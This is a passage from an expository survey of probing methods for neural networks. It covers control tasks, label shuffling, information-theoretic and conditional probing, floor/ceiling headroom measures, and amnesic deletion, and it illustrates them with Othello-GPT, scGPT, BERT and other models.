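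An untrained network like Lovering and colleagues' should also have a selectivity of about zero. Its first layer multiplies the whole board by a matrix of weights, with no built-in information about which cells are adjacent. If these weights are random and independent, shuffling the cells has the same effect as drawing new random weights. Positive selectivity in a later layer must then come from something the network learned in training about the arrangement of the board, so this control serves a similar purpose to a comparison with a randomised network.

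The shuffled-board control does not test what Hewitt and Liang's control tests, though. Its labels still follow a rule that applies to every board, so the probe does not have to memorise anything arbitrary. The network also never trained on shuffled boards. If it loses information about where the pieces are because the boards are unfamiliar, control accuracy falls and selectivity rises, whether or not the network represents bridges.

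Lovering and colleagues found high selectivity for patterns that would win the game at once and slightly lower selectivity for the same patterns when they were not yet connected to the edges of the board. Two patterns related to ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge, had low selectivity because probes could detect them easily even in the control. The researchers suggest this is because edge patterns can appear in fewer places. Judged by accuracy alone, the two ladder patterns would have seemed to be some of the best represented.

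### Shuffling the labels

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels and leave the inputs unchanged. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict, from the activations for two country names, whether the countries share a border. For the control, they randomly reassigned the labels among the pairs of countries and repeated this ten times. The probes scored 81–87% on the real labels and 49–52% on the shuffled ones.

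This method is too lenient when the labels depend on something simple, such as how far a game has progressed. Suppose a probe predicts whether a square in Othello is empty, and half of the examples come from move 10 and half from move 50. As calculated earlier, 78% of squares are empty after move 10 and 16% after move 50. A probe that uses only the move number can predict "empty" at move 10 and "occupied" at move 50, and it will be correct 81% of the time. If a researcher shuffles all the labels together, about 47% of the squares are labelled "empty" at both moves. The best strategy is then to always predict "occupied", which is correct 53% of the time. The probe therefore has a selectivity of 28 points, although it has extracted nothing about the board beyond the move number.

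If the researcher exchanges labels only between examples with the same move number, the proportions remain 78% and 16%. The control probe also scores 81%, so selectivity is zero. Researchers have done this by exchanging the labels of whole sequences or by shuffling labels separately at each position.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) made control labels by giving each input the complete series of labels from another input. The study is mainly about what happens when researchers delete a probe's direction from the activations, and it used small networks trained on three tasks. In the parity task, the label is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, called Dyck, it is the number of open brackets, and in the S₃ task it is the order of three items after the rearrangements so far. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of a guess based only on the position in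 the sequence, and the control column gives the range of average accuracies across networks and layers.

| Task | Position baseline | Control probes | Real probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.00% | 49.80–50.20% | 99.97–100% |
| Dyck | 24.23% | 24.15–24.32% | 100% |
| S₃ | 17.71% | 17.47–17.88% | 93.83% on the transformer, close to 100% on the others |

The bracket task has 11 possible labels, so guessing uniformly at random would score only 9%. The position baseline is much higher, partly because the first symbol must open a bracket and so has only one possible label. Researchers using a control that ignored position could have credited the probe with some of this difference.

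In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks and saved the activations at every token. They then inserted the activations from one token into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labeled those activations by whether the answer was correct. A linear probe was trained to predict the label from the activations. Earlier tokens led to a correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have done well just by estimating how far along the reasoning was. To control for this, they shuffled the labels separately at each position.

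They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen successful example a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the 25 tasks, the real probes scored 0.836 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 on Qwen 2.5 7B. With the labels shuffled within each position, the scores fell to 0.552 and 0.532, so position explains little of the probes' performance.

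Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a second control, in which they gave every example at a given position the same random label. This is close to Hewitt and Liang's original idea, with positions in place of words. The control probes scored 0.615 and 0.599, higher than in the first control. The difference was much larger for one task on Qwen, which involves keeping track of three objects as people swap them. The real probe scored 0.802, and subtracting the reported selectivities gives control scores of 0.711 for one random label per position and 0.532 for labels shuffled within positions. The probe could thus recover much about position from the activations, but position was of little use for predicting the real outcome.

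### What the shuffles leave out

In a control task, a word has the same arbitrary tag in training and testing, so a probe with enough capacity can memorise the tags and score highly. When a researcher instead shuffles labels between examples, what the probe memorises in training doesn't help with the test examples. Even a very powerful probe can then do no better than the position baseline, unless information leaks between the two sets. This is why Jiang's control scores are close to that baseline, and probes with more capacity would not raise them. Jiang addressed capacity separately by using linear probes and checking that adding a hidden layer improved accuracy by no more than 0.75 points at the most important layers.

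Shuffling the labels can even favour a probe that memorises. Suppose that 75% of the labels are "empty" and 25% "occupied", with no connection to the input. A probe that does not memorise learns to predict "empty" every time and scores 75%. A probe that has memorised the training examples gives each test example the label of the most similar training example, so it predicts "empty" about 75% of the time, roughly at random. Its expected score is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. If both probes do equally well on the real task, the one that memorises has a selectivity 12.5 points higher.

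Unlike shuffling within positions, exchanging whole sequences can reveal leakage. If positions from the same game are in both the training and the test data, a probe may recognise the game and reuse its labels. It can still do this after whole sequences are exchanged, because all positions in a game get their labels from a single other game, so the control accuracy rises above the baseline. Shuffling within positions breaks up the series of labels and hides the leakage. Jiang kept all examples from one sequence or question on the same side of the split, as did Mehrafarin and Konstas. But whole sequences are easy to exchange only if they have the same length, as in Jiang's tasks, and written reasoning can vary in length by hundreds of tokens.

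Swapping labels between whole Othello games should lower a probe's accuracy to about 62%, the accuracy Nanda and colleagues got by guessing from the square and move number. The swap removes the link between the labels and the moves but keeps the effect of the move number. Li and colleagues' probes scored about 74% on a randomised network, so even that network would have a selectivity of about 12 points.

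### The objection that control accuracy depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang described control tasks as tasks that only the probe can learn. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) challenged the assumption that control accuracy therefore measures only the probe. They had developed an alternative to probes in which the language model GPT-2 predicted the label as the next token. They trained a prefix, which is a set of vectors placed before the sentence, and kept GPT-2's weights fixed.

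On part-of-speech tagging, prompting scored 94.3% with the trained GPT-2, slightly better than a nonlinear probe at 94.0% and well above a linear one at 89.6%. With a randomised GPT-2, prompting scored 13.1%, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the two probes scored 47.9% and 38.8%. Prompting therefore seemed to learn the least by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan got the opposite result from a control task, in which prompting was the least selective method. They then repeated the control task on the randomised GPT-2.

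| Method | Arbitrary tags, trained GPT-2 | Arbitrary tags, randomised GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained | Selectivity, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 | 19.80 | 5.48 |
| Nonlinear probe | 69.58 | 45.71 | 24.43 | 2.18 |
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 | 40.81 | 3.08 |

Randomising the network changed control accuracy, so Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that it depends on the activations as well as the probe.

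A defender of control tasks can accept this result. To solve a control task, a probe has to recognise the word and then recall its arbitrary tag. The network never encountered the random tags in training, so its activations affect only how easy the first step is. The drop in accuracy shows that words are harder to recognise in the randomised GPT-2, not that the trained one had encoded the tags. Hewitt and Liang had already relied on differences in how easily words can be recognised when they compared ELMo's two layers, and they emphasised that accuracy depends on both the activations and the probe.

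Randomising their own network instead raised the control accuracy. A linear probe memorised more tags from the LSTM with random weights (75.7%) than from either layer of ELMo. One likely reason is that this LSTM kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2's parameters. The two studies also used different architectures and trained their probes differently, so the cause remains uncertain.

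The defender can also point out that the control task exposed memorisation that the test with the randomised network had missed. Prompting the trained GPT-2 got 74% of the arbitrary tags right, so a learned prefix can memorise a great deal. Prompting may have failed with the randomised network because a prefix can only work through the network's own layers, and these were random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan acknowledge that the prefix might still learn part of the task.

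The objection does limit how researchers can use selectivity. Selectivity is a sound way to choose between two probes on the same activations, since both receive the same information about word identity. Between two layers or two networks, a difference in selectivity may only mean that words are harder to identify from one of them. The probe on ELMo's second layer had the higher selectivity but was slightly less accurate on the real tags, so the result does not establish that this layer represents parts of speech better. It is safer to report the real and control accuracies separately, for both the trained and the randomised network.

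Control tasks have a more basic limit when the probe is trained on games. They measure whether a probe can memorise, but a probe on a board game could instead learn simple rules, such as that a recently placed disc probably still has the colour of the player who placed it. Such a rule applies to new games but does not help with arbitrary labels. Garg's classifier, which reached 80% in Othello with features of this kind, would fall to about 62% if its labels came from other games, a selectivity of 18 points.

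## The view that a score must exceed what the input gives away

Some researchers train a classifier on simple features of the input to measure how well simple rules do without the network. On this view, a probe's score is evidence about the activations only to the extent that it exceeds the classifier's score.

### Why the board is always "encoded"

The theory behind this comparison starts from an argument that probing, as researchers usually describe it, asks a question with a known answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and the activations R:

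I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to state the label. H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who already has the activations. Suppose that a square is equally likely to be black, white or empty. Stating its contents takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Anyone with the list of moves can replay them and needs no further bits, so the moves contain all 1.58 bits about the square.

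The data-processing inequality implies that no calculation on the moves can add information about the board. A network computes its activations from the moves, so they contain at most 1.58 bits about the square. They contain exactly that much if different move sequences always produce different activations, which is almost certain when the activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activations likewise contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

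The proof does not depend on training. A randomised Othello network almost certainly gives each sequence of moves its own activations too, so in this sense it encodes the board as completely as a trained one. Whether the board is encoded is therefore a trivial question, and it is more useful to ask what the network makes easier to read.

The theory also leads to an unusual rule for choosing a probe. If q is the probability that a probe assigns to the correct label, then the average of −log₂ q is never lower than H(T | R). Every probe thus gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

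I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average of (−log₂ q)

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex. Under their definition, a probe that reads the answer is no different from one that has learned the task. They also object to penalising probes for memorising, as Hewitt and Liang's selectivity does, because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

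Taken to its limit, this rule makes the network irrelevant, because a perfect probe would score 100% on any Othello network that preserves the moves. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, writing that a perfect probe would provide insights about language and not about the activations. They recommend that future work define what it means for a probe to extract a fact easily, but they don't propose a measure.

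Their own experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. The English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and fastText's vectors left 0.39, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT beat fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, its estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative because BERT's activations determine which word is present. With limited training data, the probes could not extract from BERT's activations everything they could easily find in fastText's vectors.

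*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) connects this kind of baseline with control tasks and concludes that, for choosing a probe, changing the labels and changing the activations are equivalent as long as the change is random. Neither a fastText vector nor the move number in Othello is random, so comparing a probe with a baseline that uses such information can reveal something that arbitrary labels cannot.

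### What activations add to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead conclude from the same theorem that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but anyone who wants to know the topic would prefer the readable one. Decryption makes the information easier to use without adding any, and a network that turns a list of moves into a board could do the same.

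Instead, they measure usable information, a concept from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. H_V(T | R) is then the lowest average of −log₂ q that any probe in the family can reach, and the usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, a calculation can increase the usable information. For example, a linear probe can predict little about flips from a list of moves, but it can read the colour of every disc from a finished board.

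A simple way to apply the idea is to subtract a probe's score on a baseline B from its score on the activations. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can penalise activations for lacking information that the baseline contains. For example, an Othello layer might record only whether each disc's colour has changed since a player placed it. That doesn't reveal which discs are black, so a probe on the layer would score lower than one on a baseline that records who placed each disc, and the difference would be negative. But a nonlinear probe given both could determine every disc's colour.

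Conditional probing solves this problem by giving the baseline to both probes:

gain = score on [B; R] − score on [B; 0]

In conditional probing, one probe receives the baseline and the activations side by side, and the other receives the baseline and a row of zeros. If knowing who placed each disc is enough for 80% accuracy, the imagined layer has a gain of 20 points. With ordinary mutual information, subtraction and conditional probing agree whenever the activations determine the baseline, as BERT's activations determine the word. The imagined layer does not meet this condition because it leaves out who placed each disc. With usable information, the two methods can disagree even when the condition holds. This is because usable information does not generally follow the same additive rules, a limitation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

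Hewitt and Liang's work with ELMo left open whether its second layer really represents parts of speech less well than its first, and Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test this. With the input word vectors as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the difference between the layers under subtraction therefore came from information in the word vectors that was harder to read from the second layer. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the word vectors fades. For sentiment and the names of people and places, the choice of method made no difference.

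### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A conditional gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. If a perfect score is possible, a gain of 20 points is all that is available over a baseline of 80%, but only a third of what is available over a baseline of 40%. Garg adds the missing upper reference point in a single-author preprint from October 2026.

In this framework, the researcher declares three things: the target T, the full input I, and a set of restricted features O that summarise part of the input. The floor is the best score reachable from O, the ceiling is the best score reachable from I, and the headroom is the difference. For numerical labels, Garg measures scores by R², the share of the label's variance that the predictions explain. The reference points are then

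floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the label for someone who has O, and E is the average over examples. The probe's score is rescaled to the range between them:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with U = 0 does no better than the simple features, and one with U = 1 extracts everything the input allows. For categories, such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy in place of R².

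The floor is the level a probe's score must exceed to be evidence of anything beyond O. The word "floor" can mislead, because a probe can score below that level if the activations have lost something that O contains or if the probe cannot read it.

To estimate a floor, Garg trains several kinds of classifier on O, picks the one that scores best on separate data, and tests it once. The candidates are a linear model, a neural network with two hidden layers, and two versions of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

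### Three floors for Othello

In Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg built three sets of features that don't simulate flips, each set containing the one before.

- **Position:** the square and the move number.
- **Recency:** also whether one of the last four moves was on the square and by which player, and how far the square is from the latest move.
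- **Placement:** also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did so, and how many moves ago.

The placement features describe the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Garg used them to predict the squares in eight positions from each of 1,000 random games, and trained probes on the original Othello-GPT's activations for the same positions. The table gives U for three probes, with each probe's accuracy in the column heading. Absolute labels are black, white or empty, and relative labels are mine, theirs or empty for the player to move.

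| Features | Floor | Linear, absolute (0.745) | Nonlinear, absolute (0.892) | Linear, relative (0.986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Recency | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Placement | 0.80 (0.81 for relative labels) | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

For the last row, the calculations are

- linear, absolute: (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ −0.28, or −0.30 with the unrounded floor
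- nonlinear, absolute: (0.892 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.46, or 0.45 unrounded
- linear, relative: (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93, or 0.92 unrounded

The features used for the placement floor show exactly which squares are empty. These make up about 46% of the total, and Garg reports 64% accuracy on the rest, so the expected overall accuracy is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64 ≈ 0.81, which matches the measured 0.80 up to rounding. A probe can therefore beat this floor only on discs whose current colour is hard to predict without following the flips.

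The linear probe with absolute labels seems to extract a third of the available information when compared with the position features alone, but it extracts nothing extra when compared with the placement features. If it recognises every empty square, an accuracy of 0.745 means that it predicts only (0.745 − 0.46) / 0.54, or roughly 53%, of the disc colours correctly.

Activations that score below the floor could still add information to the input features, as in the imagined layer that records only colour changes. Garg therefore also ran conditional probing, with linear probes throughout. A probe on the placement features scored 0.768, and adding the activations left the score almost unchanged at 0.767. When the labels were relative instead, matching how the network distinguishes the players, adding the activations raised the score from 0.808 to 0.989.

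The value of 0.45 for the nonlinear probe is less certain. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions, fewer than in the original study, and describes the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time, which would give U ≈ 0.92 against the same floor. Some of the difference could come from leakage, because they did not keep all positions from a game on the same side of the train/test split. Their best linear probe scored 79.6%, which gives U ≈ −0.02, so more training data does not lift the linear probe with absolute labels above the floor. For the nonlinear probe, whether the network appears to encode about half of the effect of flips or nearly all of it may depend on the amount of training data.

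### When the full input does not settle the answer

Outside board games, the highest possible probe score is often below 1 because even the full input leaves some uncertainty about the label. A low score may therefore be due to the data rather than the network. Garg tested this with a simulated meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining the results of several studies.

Each simulated study reports an estimate xᵢ of some effect, such as the benefit of a drug, and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures the noise due to its limited sample. The true effect also differs between studies, with a variance τ² that nobody reports. The best way to combine the studies gives each one the weight

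wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

Garg trained small transformers to predict the overall effect from the estimates and sampling variances of 32 studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the summed weights, which depends on the hidden τ². The restricted features were the sampling variances alone. To beat the floor, a network has to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates.

Because Garg wrote the simulation, the floor and ceiling could be calculated by numerical integration instead of estimated by a classifier. Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise, not variation between studies, became the main source of scatter. For the largest network, with 794,000 parameters, the results were:

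| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe score | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| More sampling noise | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before, although its raw score fell by more than a third. The lower score need not mean that the network's representation had deteriorated, because the highest score any probe could have reached also fell, by almost as much as the headroom. Conditional probing alone would not have shown this. With linear probes, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom, estimated in the same way, fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

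Headroom can shrink for two reasons, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity and weak identification. Under weak target sensitivity, the target barely depends on τ², so the sampling variances alone almost determine it and the floor rises towards the ceiling. For example, suppose there are two equally precise studies. If both sampling variances are 0.1, the summed weights fall from 20 to 4 when τ² rises from 0 to 0.4. If both are 10, the sum falls only from 0.200 to 0.192. Under weak identification, the target may still depend on τ², but the scatter is too noisy to infer τ² well, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. In Garg's experiment, the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.36, so weak identification was the main cause.

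Although U stayed stable, the network's prediction error grew twelvefold after the change. The error also rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator given the true τ². No network could close this gap completely, since τ² is hidden, but this network may also have stopped making good use of information that a probe can still extract.

### Single-cell biology

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. The counts vary between cells partly because of biology and partly because the machine captures only a sample of the molecules. Greater sequencing depth, roughly the number of molecules read, reduces the sampling noise. Depth therefore corresponds to the sampling variances in the meta-analysis, and a gene's biological variation corresponds to τ².

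Garg used this parallel to probe scGPT, a transformer trained on single-cell data. The target has the same form as before, but the inverse of the depth replaces σᵢ² and the gene's biological variation replaces τ². The floor uses depth alone, and the ceiling uses depth and the counts.

Unlike in Othello, no program can compute the correct label, because the true biological variation is unknown. Garg split the cells of each dataset into two random halves, estimated the variation from one half to make the labels, and used the other half for the floor, the ceiling and scGPT's input. If all three had used the same cells as the labels, repeating the calculation that produced the label could have reached the ceiling.

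| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | scGPT probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 10k | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Blood cells, 20k | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Breast tumour | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Lung tumour | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The scGPT probes achieve similar shares of the possible improvement over depth alone in the two datasets. The raw scores make scGPT's representation of the target look far better in the first dataset, but depth alone already reaches 0.60 there and only 0.13 in the second. Depth is not purely technical here, since Garg's value for each gene also reflects how common that gene's RNA is in the dataset.

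These values of U are approximate. Garg estimated the ceilings from 27 summaries of the counts and depths, which discard some information, so the true ceilings may be higher and the true U lower. The probes also received scGPT's activations compressed to 64 numbers, which may have lowered their scores and made U too low. Neither problem is likely to reverse the comparison between the first two datasets, whose floors differ by 0.47.

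Other researchers have found that simple baselines match single-cell models on different tasks. Garg cites a 2025 study by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, in which deep-learning models did not outperform simple linear ones at predicting the effect of altering genes. In a 2026 audit of scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that the biological structure in the models' attention added nothing beyond basic statistics about each gene. These results concern predictions and attention, so they don't show what a probe would find in the activations, but they make it risky to assume that a high score on biological data requires a sophisticated model.

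### Place names and true statements

Garg also calculated floors for published probes on language models, using only the spelling or wording of the input. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Meta's Llama-2 language models represent the locations of named places. For places around the world, counts of short letter sequences in the names reached an R² of 0.61, against 0.88 to 0.91 for the probes, so the probes recovered 70–77% of the headroom above that floor. For places in New York City, spelling reached 0.33, perhaps because the names often contain boroughs and street numbers. The probe on the smaller model scored 0.22 and the one on the larger model 0.36, which is within the floor's margin of error. Marks and Tegmark had found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Wording alone predicted the truth of number comparisons with 97–99% accuracy, so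 a high probe score on those is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But when both methods were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier fell to 49%, about chance, while the published probes scored 97%.

### Which features belong in the floor?

In the Othello table, the same linear probe on the same network has a U of 0.33 or −0.30, depending on which features set the floor. Adding features that approximate flips would raise the floor further. If a researcher added enough features to fully simulate the game, the floor would reach 1 and no probe could exceed it.

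The choice of where to stop therefore needs a reason. In Othello the reason is clear, because the claim being tested is that the network tracks flips, and the placement features contain everything about a square's own history except flips. Comparing a probe with this floor does not test whether the network can work out who placed each disc, which takes some computation when players can pass. A probe that scores 0.80 may therefore be reading something the network learned other than the effect of flips.

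For cases without an obvious stopping point, Garg recommends choosing the target, the full input and a nested series of feature sets before looking at any probe scores, and reporting U for all of them. In a chemistry example, Garg trained a network called TabPFN to predict the difference between two energy levels of a molecule, then probed it for each level separately. The smallest feature set contained the molecule's atoms and charge, and the largest added its rough shape and several electrical and thermal properties. For the lower level, U fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 between the smallest set and the largest, so the conclusion hardly depends on which set is used. In Othello, the choice of feature set affects the conclusion for absolute labels but not for relative ones.

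Stating the features in advance stops researchers from choosing the floor that makes their result look best. It does not show that the list is complete, and a critic can always propose another simple feature. Other researchers can check such a proposal using only the published inputs, labels and data split, because a floor can be calculated without the network.

### Floors and ceilings that are too low

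A classifier's score is only a lower bound on what its features can predict, for the same reason that a probe's score is only a lower bound on mutual information. Estimated floors and ceilings therefore tend to be too low, and both errors raise U. Suppose that a probe scores 0.80, the true floor is 0.70 and the true ceiling is 0.90:

- With the correct values, U = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50.
- With an estimated floor of 0.60, U = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.
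- With an estimated ceiling of 0.85, U = 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67.

In Garg's results, the Othello placement floor of 0.80 came from gradient boosting. A linear classifier on the same features reached only 0.76. Using that lower floor changes U for the linear probe with absolute labels from −0.30 to −0.07, so the probe scores below both floors. The linear floor is the fairer comparison for a linear probe, because gradient boosting can combine features in ways that the probe cannot, but the gradient-boosted floor is a stricter test of whether the score requires anything beyond placement.

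The ceiling also depends on the choice of classifier. In the meta-analysis, the exact ceiling was 0.82, but a linear model trained on the full input reached only 0.63. A linear probe that scored 0.60 had a U of 0.95 against the lower ceiling, but would have a U of about 0.73 against the exact one. The 0.95 means that the probe scored nearly as well as a linear model on hand-built features, which is a much weaker claim than that it recovered 95% of the available information.

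U also becomes unstable when the headroom is small. Garg examined probes by Chen and colleagues that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with a chatbot. For education, wording alone scored 0.97 and the published probe scored 0.96. That one-point difference gives a U of −0.24. Language models instructed to play users with particular attributes wrote these conversations, so the text contained many clues. Because the headroom is so small, Garg compares the raw scores instead.

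A floor below chance causes another problem. A classifier that learned from the wording of "larger than" statements which ones are true got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same clues now pointed to the opposite answer. The floor was therefore 0.00, and a probe with 55% accuracy on these statements would have a U of 0.55, even though guessing would score 50%. Garg does not calculate U in such cases.

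### When adding features lowers the floor

In practice, adding features can lower a floor, even though a classifier could in theory ignore them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, August 2026) showed this with a similar control for a different problem, detecting whether a language model had already seen a benchmark's questions during training. A linear probe tries to distinguish the suspect questions from comparable ones the model has not seen. Since the two sets may also differ in topic or style, a second classifier tries to distinguish them by surface features such as length, character sequences and the average of the input word vectors. The obvious measure of contamination is the probe's accuracy minus the surface classifier's.

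Braun tested this measure on simulated activations with no contamination, where it should report a false positive about 5% of the time.

| Number of surface features | Surface classifier's accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

The surface classifier became less accurate as it received more features, because it had to estimate more weights from the same few hundred examples. The probe's accuracy did not change, so the gap between their accuracies grew until almost every uncontaminated model looked contaminated. Adding features as a precaution would therefore have made the test less reliable.

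A floor is more likely to be too low when there are few examples per feature. Garg computed the Othello floors from a handful of features and hundreds of thousands of labelled squares, so they are probably close to the best possible. The language-model floors used thousands of letter and word sequences with far fewer examples, and Garg acknowledges that a stronger classifier could raise them.

Braun stopped subtracting the surface classifier's score and instead tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The test adds up the accuracies with weights that sum to zero, so any constant subtracted from every layer cancels out. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to read in deeper layers, and Braun had to estimate that trend by splitting the unseen questions into two groups that differed in style. On real models, this estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much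 as the results expected by chance. Including its uncertainty raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A floor is also a measurement with its own error, so a probe that beats it by a small margin may not do so with another sample.

### Who did the computing?

Even when the floor is reliable, a score above it could mean that the network calculated the flips or that a powerful probe did. The comparison with random weights helps to separate these explanations, since the best score of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe on the randomised network falls below the placement floor (U ≈ −0.27). With relative labels, even a linear probe scores 0.986 on the activations, while a linear classifier scores about 0.80 on the placement features. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out a long series of flips, so the network must have done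 most of that calculation.

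## The view that only information the model uses counts

A probe can pass all three earlier comparisons even if the information it detects has no effect on the output. For example, an Othello network might encode the discs in the corners in activations that its later layers don't use. Researchers who hold this view therefore want evidence that changing the information changes the output. Two papers on language argued for this in 2020.

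### A property the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task in which a property could not help, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made tense useless by keeping only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of unfiltered pairs.

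Ravichander and colleagues found that probe accuracy was nearly the same for networks that might have used a property and networks that had no reason to. A tense probe scored 82.9% on an LSTM trained on ordinary pairs and 82.8% on one trained only on past-tense pairs. Guessing would score 50%. They also tested whether the subject and the object were singular or plural, and they tried four ways of encoding a sentence. The largest of the twelve gaps was 2.6 points.

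Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors, tense accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still about the same with and without the filter. The filter's tense labels agreed with those of the probing dataset only 89% of the time, so it probably missed some present-tense sentences.

Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic experiment. They trained an LSTM to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so it had no connection to the answer. A probe could still tell from the activations, well above chance, whether a string contained a c. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information the task doesn't require.

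### Deleting a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly, by deleting a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. To delete a single direction, given by a vector w of length 1, they could replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (w · h)w

After this step, the weighted sum w · h′ is zero for every input, so a probe with weights w gives the same output every time. But other directions may still carry the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains until a new probe does hardly better than the majority baseline.

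Any large deletion can damage a network, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results, in percent, for the last layer when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Without deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions deleted | Words correct, property deleted | Words correct, random deletion |
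|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the starts of phrases in BERT with 85% accuracy, but deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered that accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by about 4. Without the part-of-speech information, BERT also sometimes predicted words of the wrong part of speech, such as "rotate" for "and", "say" for "of" and "final" for "a".

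The result for grammatical roles is much weaker, because BERT has 768 activations at each word and deleting 738 random directions also destroys almost everything. Elazar and colleagues then gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for grammatical roles, so the deletion for grammatical roles had removed other information too.

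Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, but with only six properties they could easily have missed a moderate one. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for their main point, because a single example is enough to show that a property can be easy to read with a probe and still be harmless to delete.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

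Games allow a stricter test because a researcher can predict exactly how the output should change. If a network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, changing one disc in that representation should make the network predict the legal moves for the altered board.

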